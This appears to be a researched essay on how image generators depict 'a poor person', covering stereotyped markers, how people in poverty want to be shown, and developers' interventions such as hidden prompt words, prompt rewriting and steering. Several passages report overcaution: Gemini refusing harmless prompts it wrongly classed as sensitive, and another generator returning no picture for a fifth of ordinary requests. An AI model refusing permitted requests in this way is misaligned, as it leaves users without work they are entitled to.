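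If image generators mostly showed poor people as children, viewers might conclude that poor adults are to blame for their poverty. *User Views of Fundraising* (Breeze and Dean, 2012) describes children as the typical "deserving" recipients of charity because nobody can blame them for their situation.

A picture of an old man sleeping in the street avoids showing a child or a distant country, but it suggests that poverty means homelessness and that homelessness means sleeping rough. Dean (2015) cites an official estimate that 2,414 people slept rough in England on any one night in autumn 2013. Local authorities accepted just over 52,000 households as homeless in 2013/14, and single mothers headed 46% of them. Most poor people have a home, and many have a job. According to *People Living in Poverty On What They Can't Live Without* (Baah, 2020), about 56% of people in poverty in the United Kingdom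 were in a working family.

All four pictures could be accurate, since many people like those shown are poor. The objections are to what each picture suggests when it is generated for the prompt "a poor person". Hutchinson and colleagues make this point with the prompt "an angry person". Neither the prompt nor a portrait of a Black woman is offensive on its own, but a generator that returns that portrait for that prompt may reproduce the stereotype of the angry Black woman. A safety filter that checked the prompt and the picture separately would pass both. Since the words that go with a picture can make it offensive, different words should sometimes be able to make it acceptable.

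### Making poverty visible

The generator also has to make it clear that the person is poor. Without visible markers of poverty, viewers can't tell, but those markers easily turn the person into a caricature.

Dean asked 41 students at an English university to "draw what homelessness looks like" in five minutes. Thirty-one drew someone sleeping rough, 25 drew someone dishevelled, and 18 showed begging or someone receiving money. Excluding four drawings of families, men appeared in 24 drawings and women in three. Nobody drew a homeless person with a job or in education. The students had probably seen most of these markers in the street or in the media, which is why they are so easy to recognise.

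Editors of British newspapers and magazines rely on a few markers too. According to the New Statesman, a favourite picture for stories about poverty, taken in 2008, shows a boy kicking a football outside a derelict building in Glasgow, with graffiti, long grass and a shopping trolley. Journo Resources, a website for journalists, warns that such clichés can undo careful reporting, and mentions pictures of council estates that no longer exist.

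Generated pictures of disabled people have a similar problem. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier survey of people with disabilities, which found that generators often drew disabled people as wheelchair users and as sad or lonely. The equipment was sometimes more visible than the person. A wheelchair makes a disability easy to recognise, but many disabled people don't use one.

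Removing stereotypical markers from a picture may also remove its subject. Barve and colleagues scored pictures with a checklist of possible stereotypes, where 0 means none are present and 1 means all are. Their rewriting method lowered the score for "a photo of a felon" from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer seemed to show a felon. The same would probably happen with "a poor person", since the automated judges in Dai and colleagues' test could rarely tell richer scenes from poorer ones.

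Some markers of poverty, however, do less damage than others. Dirt and torn clothes suggest that the person is neglected or careless, whereas an unpaid bill on a clean kitchen table shows only a shortage of money. One Indian participant in the South Asian focus groups objected to pictures of dirty Adivasi (indigenous) villages because the real ones are clean and beautiful, "even if there is poverty". But gentler markers are harder to recognise, especially abroad. Many British viewers would understand a food bank parcel, but viewers in Malawi might mistake it for ordinary groceries.

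Bianchi and colleagues go further and call generating "the face of a poor person" problematic in itself. They argue that a generator cannot depict a characteristic that has no visual counterpart without making dangerous assumptions. This is convincing if the face has to *look* poor, because a close-up leaves no room for a bill or a kitchen, and viewers would have to recognise poverty from skin, teeth and expression. If it only has to be a face that a poor person could have, almost any face will do. A generator could pick one at random without assuming anything about who is poor, but viewers would not recognise the result as a picture of poverty.

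### How people in poverty want to be shown

Breeze and Dean took fundraising pictures to homeless hostels in four English cities and discussed them with 38 young people. Most accepted stereotyped pictures if these raised more money. One said, "you can't have morals when you're homeless". The participants depended on the charities for shelter or food, so their acceptance is better evidence of their weak position than of approval. Another participant worried that such pictures left the public with "their judgemental views".

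Their reactions to pictures of older men depended heavily on context. They thought the familiar image of a bearded man sitting on cardboard oversimplified homelessness. One feared that it let people think, "It's alright, I haven't got a beard and I don't drink that much". But many praised an advert about an older man called Steve, because its text explained how he had become homeless. Most rejected a picture of a bearded man that a foreign charity had stuck to the underside of dustbin lids, with a caption about people looking there for food. Breeze and Dean report that the main problem was the placement and its message, since the picture was similar to others in the discussion.

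The participants also disliked depictions of constant sadness. One said that if somebody filmed them on the street, "we'd all be laughing". Greene (2017) interviewed 42 homeless people and charity staff about three adverts. The homeless participants wanted to see more of the homelessness that happens out of public view. They accepted pictures of pain if the context preserved people's dignity and presented poverty as temporary.

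The Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British anti-poverty organisation, developed its photography guidance with people who had experienced poverty. Heeley's *Capturing hope and resilience in communities tackling hardship* lists the principles, which include everyday moments, a range of places and communities, warm natural light and a camera level with the person. The resulting photographs show people shopping, cooking and repairing cars. The photographer Matt MacPake recalls an elderly couple in Doncaster who proudly showed him their Elvis-themed bedroom, a kind of personal detail that an image generator is unlikely to add to a picture of hardship by default.

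Hopeful pictures can mislead too, because warm light and smiles may make poverty look comfortable. Adeboye and Heeley write in *Visual empathy* that the foundation did not want to gloss over the negative side, and that participants could choose to include a negative part of their experience. The photographer gave everyone a printed copy of their picture, including people who had decided not to let the foundation publish theirs.

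Much of the guidance concerns who controls the picture. In a project by the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World, participants decided where, when and how the photographer would take their pictures, and chose the final ones. In the movement's *Changing Perceptions Through Ownership of Image*, one participant called this "empowering". *The people in the pictures*, a report on aid photography, quotes a girl in Jordan's Za'atari refugee camp who had learned photography: "I want to take the photos, not be an object". A developer can copy the eye-level camera and the everyday setting, but an invented person cannot control their picture, so following the rest of the guidance would mean consulting real people in poverty about the defaults.

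Such consultation would not produce a picture that everyone agrees on. Bond (2017), a British network of aid organisations, reports on research in which most people who had appeared in aid organisations' material were satisfied with it, but some worried about how audiences would see them. Views within their communities differed from person to person and changed over time.

### Are all the objections equally strong?

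The argument depends partly on treating "a face" of poverty as "the face" of poverty. One picture of a poor child in Lahore doesn't make South Asian children the face of poverty. That takes repetition, so the third premise counts more against a generator that always draws the same group than against one picture from a generator that varies, though a viewer may be offended by the picture either way.

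Offence is also different from harm. A picture offends if someone who sees it feels insulted, and harms if it leaves people worse off, for example by making an employer think less of Black applicants. People who already believe a stereotype may find a stereotyped picture ordinary, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the picture is harmless. A picture can also offend a viewer without changing what anyone believes or does. A developer who only tried to minimise complaints would give too much weight to the groups that complain most effectively.

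Some pictures are worse than others, even if every picture is open to some objection. A picture of a Black man in rags holding out a cup combines a racial stereotype with demeaning details, whereas a picture of a Black man checking a bill at his kitchen table avoids at least the demeaning details. The young people in the hostels made a similar distinction when they accepted most of the stereotyped pictures but rejected the one on the dustbin lid. Barve and colleagues also warn against treating every familiar detail as harmful, arguing that traditional dress on a sushi chef can make a picture more authentic.

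A picture's purpose and caption can remove some objections. If a story is about drought in Malawi, readers have little reason to object that the farmer in the picture is Malawian. JRF's *Reporting poverty*, a guide for journalists, found that the best coverage balances statistics, individuals and systems. A portrait can't provide statistics, but a one-sentence caption could tell readers how common poverty is in different groups. The person pictured would then no longer have to represent all of those groups, as long as the caption stays with the picture.

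Many prompts don't raise the problem. A picture of "a cyclist" must also show some skin colour, but few people would feel insulted to see their group on a bicycle. The argument applies only when a label carries stigma or prestige, and it is strongest when people already associate that label with a particular group. "A poor person" meets both conditions, as do "a criminal" and "a beautiful person".

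### Four ways to avoid choosing a face

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a picture could leave open whatever the prompt leaves open. Ideally, it would fit every scene the prompt could describe, and no others. A generator could blur the background, turn the person away from the viewer or draw a stick figure.

An image can leave out the face and skin colour and still show the stereotype. Dean's students drew with black pens on white paper, so they didn't have to choose a skin colour, and ten of the drawings had figures of no clear gender. Most of the students still drew rough sleeping and dishevelled people. The emoji results suggest that some viewers would also take an uncoloured figure to be white. Hiding the face is a further problem for homeless people, whom the public already sees as "faceless", according to one of the students. But JRF offers anonymity to people who want it, so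 a hidden face isn't always disrespectful.

A picture could also leave the person out. JRF suggests objects or metaphors for the forces of poverty, and Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* recommends maps, diagrams and data graphics to charities. Such images work better in a report on poverty than in a story about somebody's life, and they don't show the person the user asked for. Objects also suggest a place, as with the North American front doors that Stable Diffusion drew by default.

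Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest returning several pictures that cover different readings of the prompt. They expect this to be more practical, because pictures often can't be as vague as words. The developer still has to decide which differences count. Two sexes, three age bands and six racial or ethnic groups make 36 combinations, and a set of four pictures can show at most four. Varying the faces also doesn't fix the markers of poverty, since four people from different groups could all be wearing the same torn coat.

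User studies provide some support for varied sets. Experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues found that varied sets lowered viewers' estimates of how common the stereotype was. Barve and colleagues asked 17 people in the United States to compare original pictures with less stereotyped ones, which were often more varied. Participants preferred the less stereotyped set in 72 of 153 comparisons and the original in 66, with no clear preference in 15. One participant found that the light-skinned women shown for "a beautiful person" matched expectations, but preferred the mixed set after seeing it. The new pictures also differed in setting and clothing, so the near-even split is weak evidence about the effect of the mix of people alone.

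A set of four images also leaves the final choice to the user. Someone who needs one picture for a slide will pick one, perhaps the most stereotyped, and the audience won't see the other three.

The generator could ask what the user wants before drawing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected quality of the best result after the answer, minus the expected quality of the best result without it. Suppose half the users who type "a poor person" want someone in Ohio, the other half want someone in Malawi, and neither group would accept the other country. A guess would satisfy half of them, while asking which country they want could satisfy nearly all. Asking about the colour of the wall would have very little value for most users.

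The researchers tested this with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and then answered up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version they had trained to ask more useful questions. With the trained version, participants answered fewer questions per round (2.8 on average instead of 4.9) and finished sooner (in 440 seconds instead of 534). Their final pictures also improved more, with similarity to the photograph rising by 0.016 instead of 0.0085 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

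Those gains are small, perhaps because the participants' first prompts already had a median length of 74 words. A three-word prompt leaves far more to ask about. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) reports an earlier test with simulated users, in which assistants that asked questions at least doubled an automated score for how well the picture matched the intended one. Those assistants also showed their assumptions in a diagram the user could edit. For "a poor person", such a diagram might list "dark skin" and "street", where the user could notice and change both without answering any questions.

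The main drawback of asking questions is the time it takes. In the study by M R and colleagues, a round took a median of about seven minutes, including writing the prompt, which is a lot for one slide. Their participants also had a photograph to match, whereas someone who types "a poor person" may have nobody in mind. The researchers acknowledge that people sometimes want the assistant to decide. A blunt question about race could be offensive, so it would be better to ask where the person lives and what the picture is for, although a user can still answer with a stereotype.

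Hutchinson and colleagues mention that a system could simply refuse to draw pictures it predicts will be harmful or offensive. Refusing to draw "a poor person" would prevent a bad picture, but a teacher with a good reason to ask would also get nothing. If the system still drew rich people, poor people would disappear from its pictures altogether. Users could also go to another generator or a stock site and find the same clichés. Researchers do not seem to have tested how users respond when a generator refuses a prompt about poverty.

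A refusal would inconvenience the user less if it came with a link to photographs of real people. *Photos that reflect reality* (Evans, 2024) describes a free British library of non-stigmatising pictures of people experiencing homelessness. Users downloaded its pictures more than 7,000 times in roughly its first 18 months, and some appeared in the media and on charity websites.

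## What happened when developers changed the defaults?

Commercial image generators usually draw "a poor person" without a follow-up question about whom the user has in mind. Their developers have instead tried to vary the people shown, and have not always told users how they do this.

### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

In July 2022, three months after OpenAI began letting selected users try its image generator DALL-E 2, the company changed how the generator depicted people. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied a new technique whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". It wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI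 did not publish the starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts. Since nothing followed "spells", the generator used the added word as the text of the sign.

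New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, in which a request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced the caption "BLACK MALE". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that when a prompt left race and gender open, the system added them "with weights based on the world's population".

Some critics objected to the secrecy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that it made it hard for the public to judge the quality of such models. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *DALLE*, a user complained that people who choose their words carefully to get an accurate picture had not consented to the changes. Others thought the method was shallow. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called it "a sticking plaster", and Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed the user instead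 of the model.

Adding random words to the prompt "a poor person" could in principle keep images from linking poverty with race, because the chance of choosing each word doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. But this works only if the generator follows the added words, and Stable Diffusion mostly drew darker skin even when Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person".

As a rough illustration, suppose a generator by default always draws poor people from one group, and the hidden words name that group in 20% of requests and other groups in 80%. At the success rates Dai and colleagues measured for Qwen-Image's strongest defaults, the generator would follow 97% of the first kind of request and still draw the default group in 31% of the second. That group would appear in about 44% of the pictures, more than twice the intended share. The hidden words also wouldn't change the torn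 clothes or the dusty street.

### A language model writes the prompt

With DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI moved from adding words to rewriting the whole prompt. The language model GPT-4 did the rewriting, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed GPT-4's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's words, to have it describe more diverse people.

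OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting prompts could change their meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with what users wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes without any, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside them tended to look Asian too, although describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

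OpenAI also tested a second rewriting step. Changing the system prompt raised the company's internal score for how well prompts followed its guidelines from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a specially trained language model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 without the second step, citing speed, performance and user experience.

Outside tests of reworded prompts have had mixed results. Friedrich et al. (2025), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, found that rewording mostly failed to reduce gender bias across languages and sometimes made the pictures fit the prompt less well. Barve and colleagues lowered stereotype scores by rewriting prompts, by 69% for those about occupations and by 51% for those built around an adjective, a category that would include "a poor person". But their participants often felt that the stereotyped pictures were closer to what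 they had expected.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt could reduce stereotypes in images of "a poor person" more than adding a hidden word for race, because a rewrite can also change the clothes and setting. The model could describe a woman reading an unpaid bill in a clean kitchen, but it could just as easily describe a man in rags.

### Gemini's German soldiers

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and got some that showed Black and Asian people in German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gives two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts "that should clearly not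 show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly classed them as sensitive.

Raghavan still defended the aim, because Gemini had users all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see more than one ethnicity. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. The post doesn't explain whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both.

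Some critics saw political bias. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Gemini's programming racist and "anti-civilizational". Others agreed with the aim but thought the method was crude. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, argued in *Time* that the problem came from too little thought about how people would use the system, not from too much concern with ethics.

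The images of soldiers fit the second explanation better. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi-era uniform serves no obvious political purpose, but a rule that varied race regardless of the rest of the prompt would produce it. Still, the critics who alleged political bias have a point about the rule itself, because deciding to vary race is a judgement about what pictures should look like, and Google had not explained that judgement to its users.

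"A poor person" is more like the dog walker than the soldier, because no historical fact determines the person's race. The failure with the soldiers is therefore little reason to think it would be a mistake to vary how poor people are depicted. Prompts that fall between these two cases are difficult. A request for a poor farmer in Malawi, for example, leaves age and sex open but makes a white farmer unlikely, so a rule that ignored "Malawi" would repeat Google's error.

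### How much accuracy do diversity instructions cost?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much diversity interventions reduced factual accuracy in 756 cases. Each case was a group of people who took part in a historical event. GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label which races or genders had taken part. Two people checked a sample of the labels and found about 93% correct.

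They then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without one of two added instructions, such as "from diverse racial groups", and used a classifier to label the faces. They could not test Gemini because Google had stopped it from drawing people.

The instructions reduced accuracy by an average of 11.03%. One measure of accuracy is the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without an instruction and about 56.5% with either one, a drop from about four and a half correct groups to four.

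Many of the errors occurred even without an instruction to show diversity. Without one, DALL-E 3's pictures showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part in the event, and this rose to about two more when an instruction was added. The test also applied its instructions regardless of the event, so a generator that followed them had to become less accurate whenever only one group had taken part.

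DALL-E 3's accuracy on the same measure rose to between 68.6% and 69.5% with a more careful instruction, in which a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt. That was higher than with no diversity instruction at all. The gender results are less reliable. For one instruction, the published figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical to two decimal places on all four measures, probably because of a copying error.

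Looking up the facts would help less with the prompt "a poor person". All seven racial groups include poor people, so developers could not exclude any group as historically inaccurate. They could take the proportions from census figures, but only after choosing a place and a target.

### When rewriting adds the stereotype

A language model that rewrites prompts was trained on human writing, so it may have stereotypes of its own. To look for them, Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, gave open generators 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. The four generators that processed prompts with a large language model showed more skewed groups of people than the four that did not. These generators differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence.

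Park and colleagues ran a more convincing test by removing the default system prompt from the same models. The numbers that represented a neutral prompt such as "a botanist" became less strongly associated with one gender, and gendered words appeared less often when they turned those numbers back into text. Demographic details in that text matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time.

They then had the language model identify the stereotypes that each prompt might evoke and write a new system prompt to counter them. This reduced the skew, measured against an equal split between groups, and barely affected how well the pictures followed the prompt. The method increased computing time by 5% for Qwen-Image and by 23% for another generator, SANA 1.5.

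Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied the rewriting step in commercial products. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday things, such as "a living room", 20 for each of 14 topics, including housing, work and policing. They adapted each prompt to 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, which brought the total to 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They sent them all to DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. These systems give the rewritten prompt to programmers who use them through code, but not to people who use the websites.

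The first measure shows how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt:

markedness = 1 − similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without the place

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, so rewritten prompts that named no place were most similar to the American ones. Finnish prompts about Finland scored up to 0.47. A high score is not necessarily a fault, because a prompt about Finland should differ from one that names no place. Translation may also explain part of the gap, since the American prompts stayed in English.

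The second measure, flattening, shows whether the rewriting uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. It averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For the Swiss and Nordic versions with the highest scores, at least one of those ten words appeared in between 77% and 96% of the prompts. "Snow" turned up in Finnish prompts about advertising and politics. The rewriting gave Egypt pyramids and pharaohs, Saudi Arabia deserts and palms, and Mexico sombreros and cactuses. The most flattened places were rich European countries, so flattening doesn't simply track poverty or distance from the West.

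These results concern text, and an image generator might draw the same clichés from the original prompts. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions to two open generators that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Another model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated the flattening score from those descriptions. Rewriting raised the score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. Kangaroos became distinctive of the images of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of those of Britain, only when the generators used the rewritten prompts.

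The same generator drew both versions, so this is good evidence that the rewriting itself added stereotypes. But it directly covers only four English-speaking settings (the United States, Britain, Australia and India) and a smaller test on Switzerland, and the rewritten prompts came from one system. The generators also added their own clichés, drawing bindis and dhotis for India from the original prompts. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the visually distinctive terms were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

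The study did not test poverty and covered little of sub-Saharan Africa, but its method would work well for "a poor person". Researchers could send that prompt to each system a few hundred times and count words such as "dark-skinned", "weathered" and "tattered" in the rewritten prompts. They could then give the original and rewritten prompts to a generator that doesn't rewrite them, which would show how much of the stereotype came from the rewriting and how much from the image generation.

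A system can also rewrite prompts using a rule that the user knows. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes one in which the user chooses a target, such as equal shares of three skin tones or the mix in a particular country, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group.

### Changing the model itself

Developers can also change the defaults through training, but changes made for other reasons can alter them too. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, removing sexual and violent pictures from the training set sometimes led models to draw more men and fewer women, which the company had to correct. The sexual pictures disproportionately showed women, so the filter removed many pictures of women. Partly for this reason, OpenAI relaxed the broadest filters for DALL-E 3. A filter against pictures of suffering might likewise remove many pictures of poor people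 and make the remaining ones less typical, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Retraining a large generator from scratch is usually too expensive. Smith and colleagues describe cheaper methods that train a small set of additional weights or edit a few existing ones. One method measures how far the mix of people in generated pictures is from a target mix, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Unlike a hidden word, this change stays in the model when someone uses it outside the company's website. It also sets the same target for everyone, unless the developer trains separate weights for each country or purpose.

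Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers inside the generator while it runs. Dai and colleagues changed the numbers that represent the prompt:

steered prompt = original prompt + 2 × (counter-stereotype text − stereotype text)

For a prompt about a mover, the two texts might be "a woman mover helping with relocation" and "a man mover helping with relocation". Their difference gives a direction from men towards women, and the formula moves the prompt along it.

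They compared steering with rewriting on the 1,831 scenes where Qwen-Image had leaned towards a stereotype. An AI judge rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5, and checked whether it still matched the original prompt. Only pictures that match the prompt earn credit in the combined score, which is out of 100, and they earn more the less they show the stereotype.

| Method | What the method knew about the stereotype | Stereotype score | Pictures that match the prompt | Combined score |
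|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting | Nothing | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting | Closest match in a list | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting | The correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | The correct stereotype | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
| Steering with two scenes from a language model | The correct stereotype | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

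Asking in general terms for a less stereotyped picture brought no overall improvement, because more of the pictures stopped matching the prompt. Both methods worked much better when the researchers specified which stereotype to avoid. The closest match in the list was the correct stereotype only 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct stereotype from the list, no method improved the combined score. A low stereotype score can easily mislead, since more than three quarters of the pictures in the last row no longer showed what the prompt described.

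Even the gains in the table are uncertain. When a different AI judge scored pictures for 297 of the scenes, the informed methods still reduced the stereotype but did not clearly improve the combined score. The score is also higher when a stereotype is reversed than when it is balanced, so a generator that drew every mover as a woman would score higher than one that drew women half the time.

The stereotypes about "a poor person" are well known, so a developer could name them in advance. But a fixed push from dark skin towards light skin would only replace one default with another. To produce a mix, the developer would have to vary the direction or strength of the push from picture to picture, according to a chosen target. Clothes and surroundings would need separate pushes, and side effects are likely. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents another method that requires no retraining, reports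 that stronger corrections could also change a picture's background and style. Like Google's tuning, the method produced women where men would have been historically accurate.

### What the companies publish now

The most detailed company figures come from March 2025, when OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on prompts that leave race and gender open, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". The table shows the results for pictures of one person and for a separate test of prompts such as "the founding fathers", where OpenAI expected a particular kind of person.

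| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
| Expected person shown where only one kind fits | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o's pictures were more varied than DALL-E 3's and also did better on the historical test, so variety does not have to reduce accuracy. OpenAI had changed how DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts so that they would describe more diverse people, yet nine in ten of the people in its pictures for this test were white.

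The fifth row is less impressive than it looks, because a generator with only a 5% chance per picture of departing from its usual race for a prompt would do so at least once in 20 pictures 64% of the time. The percentages also pool many prompts, so a system that made all its doctors white and all its poor people Black could look quite balanced overall.

OpenAI wrote that the model should fill in missing details according to context and show a range of possibilities, instead of always showing the most common group. It did not say what mix of people would be correct, but it aimed to eventually adapt pictures to the user's location. For an American who asks for "a poor person", that would presumably mean showing people who could plausibly live in the United States. If the user specifies someone's race or gender, OpenAI expects the model to comply, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

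OpenAI's more recent documents do not update these figures. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, includes data on race, gender or skin tone in the pictures. Both report how often the systems produce images that break OpenAI's rules, such as those on sexual content, hate and violence. An image of a dark-skinned man in rags breaks none of these rules, so a generator could produce one for every poverty prompt without affecting the results.

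Google let Gemini draw people again from August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Outside researchers have since tested its successors. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares several models with American census figures, using prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in the occupation prompts, and underrepresented Black people more than any other model tested. For example, it underrepresented them when given the prompt "A person from Baltimore", a city where most residents are Black. But its overall distance from the census was 0.312, almost the same as the best model's 0.310. On the usual definition, this means about 31 in every 100 people would have to change group to match the census.

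The excessive caution that Raghavan described may also persist. Dai and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of their requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. The prompts did not specify the stereotyped attribute, and most of the missing pictures were for scenes about race, religion and profession.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order lists manipulating how races or sexes appear in a model's output among the examples of the ideology it opposes, and it cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, an apparent reference to Gemini. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers to factual questions,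 including historical ones. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order applies only to what the government buys. Its definition of a large language model refers to systems that answer in ordinary language, so the definition fits a chatbot that draws pictures better than a separate image generator. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its system prompt or tests, without handing over the model's weights.

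Under these rules, a hidden instruction to vary the race of poor people would be risky for a supplier. An instruction to match census figures for a named country would be easier to defend as factual, especially if the supplier published it. But a supplier that left its generator's default alone would probably not have to justify it, even if the generator showed almost every poor person with dark skin, because the neutrality principle concerns judgements that developers build in on purpose.
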